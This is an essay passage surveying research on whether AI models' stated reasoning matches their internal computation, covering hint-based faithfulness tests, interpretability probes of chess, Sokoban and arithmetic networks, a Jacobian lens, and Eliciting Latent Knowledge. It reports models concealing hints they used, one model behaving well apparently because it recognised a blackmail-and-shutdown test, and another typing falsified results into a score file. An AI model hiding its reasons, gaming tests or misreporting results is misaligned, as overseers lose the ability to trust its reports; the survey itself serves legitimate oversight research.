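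This limits what evidence of confabulation can show. P.S. was wrong about why he chose the shovel, but a shovel is useful for cleaning a chicken shed. A fluent and sincere explanation, from a person or a language model, also doesn't show that the stated reasons produced the judgment.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its doctors treat some patients worse because of their names. A doctor may honestly cite only the symptoms, and the symptoms may fully justify the treatment. The hospital would still have to show doctors records that differ only in the patient's name and compare their decisions, just as Nisbett and Wilson changed one thing at a time.

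## How well language models explain their own answers

The hospital's method also works on language models, with fewer complications. A model can answer the same question with and without a planted influence and carry nothing over between attempts, whereas a doctor who sees two similar records may remember the first or guess what the study is about.

### Planting a hint

The usual test of whether a chain of thought is faithful has four steps:

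1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks it is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If a hint changes 200 answers and the text acknowledges the hint for 50 of them, the rate is 25%. Unchanged answers don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them.

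Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, the prompt began with solved questions whose correct answer was always A. Models chose A more often on the next question, and their chains of thought contained reasons for choosing it but did not mention the pattern. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers praised the quality of the stockings on the right.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports their results. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. Models rewarded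 in training for using hints used them more, but mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that the new test defined "acknowledge" more broadly.

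The definition matters a great deal. Young scored the same texts in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the text presented the answer as depending on the hint. In the other, Young searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the texts without them to a panel of three models.

| What the hint claimed | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by keywords, then a panel |
|---|---|---|
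| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly every text mentioned the professor, but only about half gave the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A chain of thought can include the opinion and a claim that the problem is being worked out independently, yet still end with the professor's answer.

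Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. Moving the target answer to position A, which adds no words to the question, produced 186 switches, or 3% of runs, while the claim about an earlier conversation produced switches in 11%. If about 3% of answers change whenever the prompt changes at all, then in over a quarter of the switches in the first row, the model would have had no influence to report.

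Young also compared the chain of thought with the final reply, which is often all that a user sees. By a rough count of keywords, 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the replies did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks the models suppress mention of the hint, but a reply would also omit it if it only summarised the case for the answer. Either way, someone who reads only the reply learns much less about what influenced the answer.

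*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where reasoning models used a hint in the question but wrote that they saw none. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests whether models give the same answer to logically opposite questions. For instance, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the pair suggests that the model leaned towards "yes" before it wrote either argument. Reasoning models also did this, though less often than other models.

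### What a missing mention proves

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests wrongly classify true but incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network's answer may depend on many influences at once, and a short explanation has room for only a few.

The researchers also ran other tests on the chains of thought that left out the hint. In one test, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. A change meant that the chain of thought had been helping to produce the answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small model. Earlier experiments had often found the opposite. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises work in which models still reached the right answer after researchers cut the reasoning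 short or inserted mistakes.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the text. Let c be the chain of thought the model writes without the hint and c′ the one it writes with it. Let p(question, text) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading that question and that text. Then

direct effect = p(hinted question, c) − p(plain question, c),

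indirect effect = p(plain question, c′) − p(plain question, c).

Suppose p is 10% for the plain question with its own text. If adding the hint but keeping that text raises p to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If keeping the plain question but inserting the text the model wrote with the hint raises p from 10% to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points. In the experiments with the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though none of the texts in this comparison acknowledged the professor.

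So the model did not simply add the text after settling on an answer. But a reader would see only an argument for the hinted answer, with no sign that a professor's opinion had slanted it. That omission is the problem for Zhu's auditor, whatever we call it.

Zaman and Srivastava's last argument is that models often mention the hint if they get enough attempts. With 16 attempts at a question, one small model acknowledged the professor's hint at least once in nearly 90% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that mentions the hint in only 10% of its texts has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16 independent attempts, and an overseer usually reads only one text. For the hints in hidden data or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference to the small models. The model that judged these texts was also unreliable. Only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported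 were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the tests that alter the reasoning, using only texts with no hint-related words, and their conclusions held.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Hint tests compare a model's stated reasoning with its behaviour. For one simple sum, researchers could compare the stated reasoning with the computation itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains the result for general readers.

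The network uses several parallel paths. One estimates the sum's rough size, while another computes its exact last digit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a component that activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. This component works like one entry in a memorised table. The network then combines the rough size with the last digit and outputs 95.

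The rough estimate is enough because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, only 95 fits. The estimate can be off by several units without causing a mistake, and no path has to carry a 1.

When someone asks the model how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, it describes the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This explanation correctly justifies the answer, and anyone can use it to check the sum, but it doesn't describe what the network did.

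Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to develop its own method of adding during training, because nobody had written down how to add inside a network. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain their judgments using shared ideas about what usually causes what.

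Anthropic acknowledges that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that the tools may produce some of what it shows. Other models may also add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and proposed that they represent each number as a point on a helix, which combines a position along a line with a position around a circle. Adding then works like moving the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten marks, starting at 6 and moving forward nine marks ends at 5. This account also does not include carrying a 1.

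### Weights that no textbook contains

The school method appears in many texts, so a model can describe it without access to its own workings. A better test of self-knowledge is to ask the model about something it could not have learned from any text.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues ran a study in 2025 much like the human study of homes and films. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options with several attributes. Randomly drawn weights determined which option was right, and the training examples contained only the choices. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The answers tracked the weights from training, though not perfectly. Further training on accurate reports improved the answers, and the improvement carried over to decisions that training had not covered.

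Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense about what buyers usually want. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than most explanations provide. But as in the human study, the attributes already had names, whereas the method in the addition case has no everyday name. A model might also get the weights right by predicting what it would choose in various cases. Its report would then describe its choices accurately even if it had no access to the process behind them.

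### When the answer needs the text

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, but it takes as input everything it has written so far. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, compare this to a person using a notepad. If a problem takes more successive steps than the network can fit into one token's computation, the model has to write down the intermediate results, and the later steps depend on them.

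Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew on this in 2025 to distinguish written reasoning that a model uses to compute its answer from written reasoning that rationalises an answer. When they made the tasks in earlier experiments too hard for models to do without writing, the relevant reasoning appeared in the text. By contrast, a model can follow a professor's hint without writing any steps, because it only has to copy a letter.

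Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, the text may not accurately describe what the model did. In one example from Anthropic, a problem required the square root of 0.64, and the chain of thought matched the network's internal work, which included the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. When another problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead there. The cosine was too hard to calculate internally, and the written steps didn't calculate it either. Such steps may mislead readers about the process, but readers can find the mistake with a calculator.

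Some passages in a long chain of thought have little effect on the answer. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, cite work in which models' checks of their own answers mostly confirmed them and rarely changed the result. Including such checks in the training data, however, made a model's first attempt right more often. This resembles distillation, in that training on checks improved the quick answer.

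Writing can also produce a different judgment instead of explaining the original one. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), models choosing between gambles almost always picked the one with the best average payoff if they reasoned in writing first. Without writing, they chose erratically and sometimes ignored the probabilities completely. A written calculation of average payoffs is a good reason for the choice that follows it, but it does not explain why the same model would have chosen differently without writing.

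### What models can do without writing

A language model comes closest to using intuition when it answers without writing anything first. Models can now do more tasks this way than they once could. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately, solved about half of the math problems that take a skilled person three and a half minutes.

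Psychologists have a well-known test of whether people look past a tempting answer. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote a version for language models. In one problem, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40. The researchers gave models 150 problems like this one. ChatGPT-4 got 95% right when it could reason in writing and 88% when it had to give only the answer.

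An older model, GPT-3-davinci-003, got just 5% right, but improved quickly when the prompt included solved examples. On one type of problem, its accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after two examples. The model had to say, for example, how long four people take to tailor four jackets if seven people take seven hours to tailor seven. The answer is always the duration stated in the question, so the model could have succeeded by repeating it. A correct explanation would describe how the work divides among the tailors, but the model may not have used that reasoning to reach its answer.

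In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested models' quick judgments about spelling by having them return only a result. After four examples, the largest version of Qwen3.5 gave the correct length of a string 95.8% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the smallest. The task is harder than it looks because language models receive tokens, not letters. Without written reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for words that were a single token to 46.2% for those split into six or more. With written reasoning, it fell only from 100% to 75%.

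The same benchmark includes edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one string into another. The best score on this task without written reasoning was 43%. GPT-OSS-20B, a different model that reasoned in writing, reached 89%.

Quick answers can also have causes that would rarely appear in an explanation. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the correct answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text.

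### When writing makes the answer worse

People who describe a face sometimes become worse at recognising it. In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues tested whether language models have similar problems, using tasks where thinking in words harms human performance. Written reasoning made models worse at recognising faces, learning a hidden grammar from example strings, and learning labels that followed a rule with exceptions. The largest drop was on the grammar task, where the reasoning model o1-preview scored 36 points below GPT-4o. These are different models, so written reasoning may not explain the whole gap. On three other tasks where thinking in words harms people, written reasoning did not consistently harm models, perhaps because models don't share the human limits involved.

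Studies from 2026 allow a cleaner comparison, because many recent models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off without changing the weights. These studies use other tasks and newer models, so they don't settle whether those earlier losses persist. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three tests of whether a model can work out what other people believe. The hardest, HiToM, includes questions like where Anna thinks that Ben thinks that Carla will look for a toy, in stories where some characters lie. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) used brainteasers, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an office across the street. Larni and colleagues included a test of whether a string reads the same backwards.

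| Model and task | Reasoning mode off | Reasoning mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, HiToM | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, beliefs in conversations (ToMATO) | 70.5% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, beliefs in conversations (ToMATO) | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, beliefs, desires and emotions (ToMBench) | 67.4% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, beliefs, desires and emotions (ToMBench) | 75.4% | 77.5% |
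| Qwen3.6-27B, palindromes | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4, brainteasers | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, brainteasers | 77.3% | 80.3% |

With the mode off, a model may still write a few steps in its reply, although the palindrome test allowed only the result. Losses still occur in recent models, but they depend on the model as well as the task. Gemma4-31B, for example, did about equally well on palindromes with the mode on or off.

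Gong and colleagues think that long reasoning itself lowers accuracy on hard questions about beliefs. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes clustered among its longest responses, at around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. But the researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is roughly that length in English, so some of the wrong answers may come from models that hit the limit before they finished. This would also explain why Qwen3-8B improved to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

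The limit doesn't as easily explain why DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B did much better when the questions had no answer options. Their chains of thought suggested that, when there were options, the models had been comparing them with the story instead of working out who believed what.

Tang reports that extended thinking lowers scores on some kinds of brainteaser, and that GPT-5.4's score on simple physics questions dropped by 26.7 points. Each category has only five questions. Tang says each question was run 10 times, but also reports 300 responses per model to 100 questions, which would be three runs each. If there were three runs, the drop is four responses out of 15, too few to show that thinking did any harm.

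A language model may get different questions right depending on whether it writes out its reasoning first. On the hardest level of HiToM, Qwen3-32B answered 58 questions correctly in both modes, another 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without it. Always picking the better of its two answers would give 146 correct answers, compared with 107 with reasoning and 97 without. Picking well requires an independent way to check the answers, because a fluent chain of thought can accompany a wrong answer as well as a right one.

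## Reading the reasoning from inside a network

Researchers can read and change every number a network computes, so they can investigate how it reached a verdict without relying on its explanation, as they did with addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the numbers are unlabeled, so researchers have to work out what they represent and whether the verdict depends on them.

### Probes and interventions

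A network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. A probe is a small separate model that predicts a concept from these activations. To build one for "the black king is exposed", a researcher would:

1. Run the network on thousands of chess positions and record the activations at one layer.
2. Label each position according to whether the king is exposed.
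3. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum w·h of the activations h, that predicts the label.
4. Test the formula on new positions.

The formula has to be simple because a powerful probe could compute the king's safety itself from the locations of the pieces. As a further check, researchers fit the same probe to a network with random weights. If it does just as well there, the result isn't evidence of what the trained network has learned.

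An intervention changes the activations while the network is running and measures the effect on the output. A researcher can set some activations to zero, copy in activations from another position, or push them towards a concept by adding the probe's weights:

h′ = h + c·w,

where c sets the strength of the push.

Only an intervention can show that a network uses a concept. Suppose a network contains two numbers, a and b, which both equal 1 when the king is exposed and 0 otherwise, and it scores the position as 3a + 0b. A probe on b perfectly predicts whether the king is exposed, but changing b has no effect on the score, while changing a from 1 to 0 lowers the score by 3.

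*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-known example in which researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They trained it only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. Probes could still recover the whole board from its activations. When the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, so it was using the board to make predictions, not merely encoding it.

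Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough change will disrupt almost any network. Researchers therefore compare an intervention's effect with the effects of similar-sized changes in other places or in random directions.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Leela's network takes future moves into account when it picks a move in a single pass, without a search program.

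In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network, Leela, looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though that move doesn't involve h4. This is easy to test because Leela has a separate list of activations for each square.

Jenner and colleagues used a method called activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on an altered copy, with a small change such as a missing piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected a weaker network's. Then they copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run, and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell, where

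log odds = log [p / (1 − p)]

and p is the probability that the network gives the move.

The rook move is the third move, counting each player's turn as one move. Patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88 in one of the later layers, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

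They also found one path this information takes through the network. Attention weights set how much information one square takes from another, and one of these weights often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting that one weight, out of about 1.5 million, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

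These results come from about 22,500 puzzles, which Jenner and colleagues selected from 900,000 because Leela solved them and the weaker network didn't. Many involve a sacrifice that the opponent captures at once, and the effects were weaker in the others. A sceptic can also argue that Leela has memorised patterns that span several moves, such as "knight sacrifice on g6, rook ready to reach h4", rather than working through the moves one by one. The experiments show that a future move influences the choice, but they don't identify the exact procedure or show that Leela compares different lines.

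Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested later moves and found effects from the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh, which seems to be near the network's limit. The effects depended heavily on the type of position. The attention weights that mattered most when the opponent recaptured on the same square mattered much less in other puzzles. Cruz also reports that the network considers more than one line, since disrupting the squares involved in one good line often made it switch to the alternative.

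Nobody has measured how much of Leela's strength comes from this look-ahead. The experiments used positions where simple pattern recognition was likely to fail, and most positions in a game aren't like that. Leela is also still much stronger with a real search, so the network's internal computation doesn't replace one.

### Right answers that the network discards

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek show that a network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. They fed the activations after each of Leela's 15 layers through the network's final move-choosing stage to see which move it would have played if it had stopped there. The rating of these moves rose slowly to about 1,100 over the first 12 layers, then jumped to 2,268 by the end.

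In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move but the network's final output was a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and they repeated the patching, attention and probe tests on 8,648 of them. They found much the same signs of look-ahead as in solved puzzles, though somewhat weaker. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own estimate of the result was still more favourable after the correct move than after the move it chose.

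The correct moves were mostly checks and captures, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. This suggested that its last layers had learned to favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations in a late layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved.

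The override also shows that a learned judgment can miss moves that the search used to train it would find. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. The network had probably never trained on those positions and followed a habit learned from more typical ones.

So "Leela looks ahead" is true of the process but a poor explanation of these moves. A faithful explanation would also need to include the preference for safety. Sandmann and colleagues showed that reducing this preference changes the move, but they didn't find exactly how the network implements it.

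### Plans for pushing boxes

Researchers have come closer to a full description for networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes through a small maze onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. These networks learned from rewards alone, without a search algorithm to imitate or a built-in simulator of the game.

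Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, which way, if any, the network would next push a box off it. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions often formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

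They then edited the network's plans in 200 levels they had built so that the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path. They added the probe's weights for "never step here" along the short path, and its weights for the right direction at the start of the long path. When they made these edits at the last layer, the network solved the level by the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random edits. In another 200 levels, they edited a box's route instead, which succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random edits.

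Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used harder levels. Their probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also tested several other probes, and the table shows how much a probe's predictive accuracy can differ from its success in changing the network's actions. The F1 score measures prediction, penalizing both missed cases and false alarms, and 100 is perfect. The last column gives the share of edits that changed the network's action as intended.

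| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The network's choice of the next box was fairly easy to predict from its activations, but editing that prediction hardly ever changed what it did. The failed edits don't prove that the network ignores the information, because Taufeeque and colleagues changed only one square at a time, and the rest of the board still contained the old plan. When they counted an edit as successful if it could produce any sensible alternative direction, the success rate for boxes rose to 82.5%.

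Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then found that they could read the plan without probes (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). The network stores its activations in 96 grids, called channels, each covering the whole board. A typical channel might be active wherever a box will later move right. The weights between channels extend this path of active squares one square at a time, and separate weights let it turn a corner. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

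Clearing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The researchers also used the description to get the network to solve a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained on boards of 10 × 10 squares. They did this by strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4.

Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, predicting the outcome of each and choosing the best. The researchers found no sign that the network assigned a value to each plan, though they had low confidence in this result. Extra computing time raised the success rate by only 4.7%. The network does seem to build, repair and select paths, and a person can follow that procedure on paper. This is the clearest case so far of researchers unpacking a fast judgment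 by recovering much of the process behind it, although they couldn't label 21 of the network's 96 channels.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The concepts in the Sokoban network were easy to name because they were directions on a board. A network that plays better than any person may use concepts that people have no words for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to people.

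"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" treats a concept as a direction in the activations of AlphaZero's network. The paper finds candidates by comparing activations along the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with activations along lines the search rejected, and looking for a direction that separates the two. It keeps a candidate only if another network could learn the concept from example positions and the concept seemed to be missing from human games.

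Four top grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and all four did better on new positions of the same kind.

All four grandmasters scored better after the lessons, but if each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, this would still have happened by chance one time in 16. Practice or an easier second set of positions could also have raised their scores. The study makes it plausible that strong players can learn from AlphaZero's internal concepts, but a larger experiment would need to compare these lessons with equal time spent on other AlphaZero games.

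The grandmasters also learned from examples, much as chick sexers do. Schut and colleagues could teach a concept without putting it into words, so better scores don't show that anyone can now state the concept, or that the four players learned the same one. The lessons may have turned a machine's intuition into a human one without producing a reason that a weaker player could check.

### Words a language model is ready to use

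Language models can describe their look-ahead in words, but those descriptions need the same tests. In one example from *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a model trained to play noughts and crosses wrote that its move would force the opponent to block on a square that was already occupied. In another, it described a board with one O and six empty squares as having two O's and one empty square. It chose the best move both times. The paper concludes that the model was probably responding to features of the prompt rather than searching through moves on an accurate internal board.

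A method from July 2026 looks for words that a model hasn't written. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens. For activations h at some layer, the researchers measure how a small change would affect the network's final activations, at that point in the text and later, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

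J = E[∂h_final / ∂h].

Multiplying the current activations, h, by J estimates what they tend to contribute to the final activations. The network's usual last step then converts this estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that h would, on average, make the model more likely to use. Because J is averaged over many prompts, these tokens reflect what the model is generally disposed to say, not only what it is about to write.

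Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the experiments. Given a prompt about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", Claude answers 8. The word "spider" appears in the lens but in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6, so the intermediate step was part of how it reached its answer.

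These readable patterns, which the researchers call the J-space, make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and hold only a few dozen concepts at a time. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

One experiment separates the two kinds of processing using a single passage of Spanish. After researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, Claude said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Like the translator who knows how a sentence should sound but can't say why, the model can write Spanish without relying on the patterns it can easily report.

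The other nine-tenths may still have a verbal description. The lens finds words the model is ready to use, but a researcher with a probe might find a name for something the model never mentions. The basic version of the lens also handles only concepts that fit in a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues consider the picture it gives approximate and incomplete. Still, their results suggest that a model's account of its reasons, even an honest one, will leave out most of what it computes.

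The lens is still useful to Zhu's auditor. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading. When researchers switched off those patterns and similar ones, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. In a real audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed falsified results into a score file. An auditor can use words like these to decide where to look, but they aren't an argument the auditor can check.

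### A reporter that repeats what people believe

Ideally, an auditor would have a tool that answers any question about what a network has worked out. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center explain why such a tool is hard to train.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor network forecasts what the security camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor may have to represent the theft, but a person watching the video sees a diamond. The goal is for a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

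The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator finds what the predictor computed about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers match whenever people are right but differ about the theft, when the owner most needs the truth.

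Mistakes in the training data make this worse. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and tampering fools them in 50. The direct translator's correct answers in those 50 cases won't match the labels, while the human simulator's answers will match all 10,000, so training will favour the simulator.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several remedies, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or slow, in the hope that translating takes less work than simulating a person. For each one, they describe a possible network on which it would fail. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so these examples don't show how often an ordinary reporter would go wrong.

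Probes face the same problem when their labels come from human judgment. The Leela and Sokoban experiments largely avoided it because their labels came from puzzle solutions and the network's later actions. In the vault example, a probe for "the diamond is there" might instead detect "the diamond is visible", and an intervention might not reveal the difference, since changing either could change the predicted video. The researchers could stage thefts to get correct labels. But a reporter could also fit those cases by predicting what someone who knew about the staged thefts would believe, and it would still give the wrong answer about a trick nobody had thought of.

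## Justifying a judgment without knowing how it was reached

The owner of the vault could avoid the problem of the reporter by opening the door and looking for the diamond. What the predictor had computed would then make no difference to what the owner should believe. Philosophers of science have long similarly distinguished how a scientist came up with an idea from whether anyone should accept it.

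### Discovery and justification

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, named these the context of discovery and the context of justification in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). Karl Popper had made much the same distinction in 1934. He thought there was no logical method for having new ideas, so he left their origins to psychology and asked only how to test them.

The best-known critic was the historian Thomas Kuhn, who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* calls the book the original manifesto of historicist philosophy of science. Kuhn found that the distinction fitted real episodes badly. He later argued that scientists choosing between theories all value accuracy, simplicity and scope, but weigh them differently. If no shared rule settles the choice, an explanation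 of why a theory won has to mention the people who chose it.

Hoyningen-Huene points out, in *Context of Discovery Versus Context of Justification and Thomas Kuhn* and earlier work, that several different distinctions between discovery and justification share that name. One is between two periods, first having an idea and then testing it. This distinction often fails because scientists test ideas while they are still forming them. Another assigns discovery to historians and psychologists, and justification to philosophers. Hoyningen-Huene takes the core distinction to be between describing what someone did and evaluating whether their grounds were good. That distinction still holds when scientists form and test ideas at the same time.

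Aufrecht (2010) argues that Reichenbach originally drew a different distinction, between how scientists actually think and the cleaned-up arguments they present in public. She also shows that Kuhn accepted some versions of the distinction, including the one between thought processes and justification. A cleaned-up argument is a post hoc explanation, but on Hoyningen-Huene's version of the distinction it can still be a good justification.

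### Conjectures from a black box

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) applies the distinction to neural networks. Philosophers were pessimistic about networks whose workings nobody could follow, while scientists were reporting breakthroughs with them. Duede thinks the philosophers had not looked closely enough at how scientists used them. Opacity is a problem when scientists treat an output as a finding or base an important decision on it. If the output only suggests a conjecture and scientists then test it in the usual way, the tests justify it.

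One of his cases is a theorem about knots that mathematicians proved after a network had pointed them towards it. Another is a 2018 study in which Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to forecast where aftershocks would strike, using the stress changes that past earthquakes had caused in the surrounding rock. The network did much better than the usual physical criterion. The researchers then found that a few simple, known physical quantities, such as the maximum change in shear stress, each explained more than 98% of the variation in its forecasts. Seismologists can test those quantities on other earthquakes without using the network. In 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a formula with two adjustable numbers forecast aftershocks about as well as the network.

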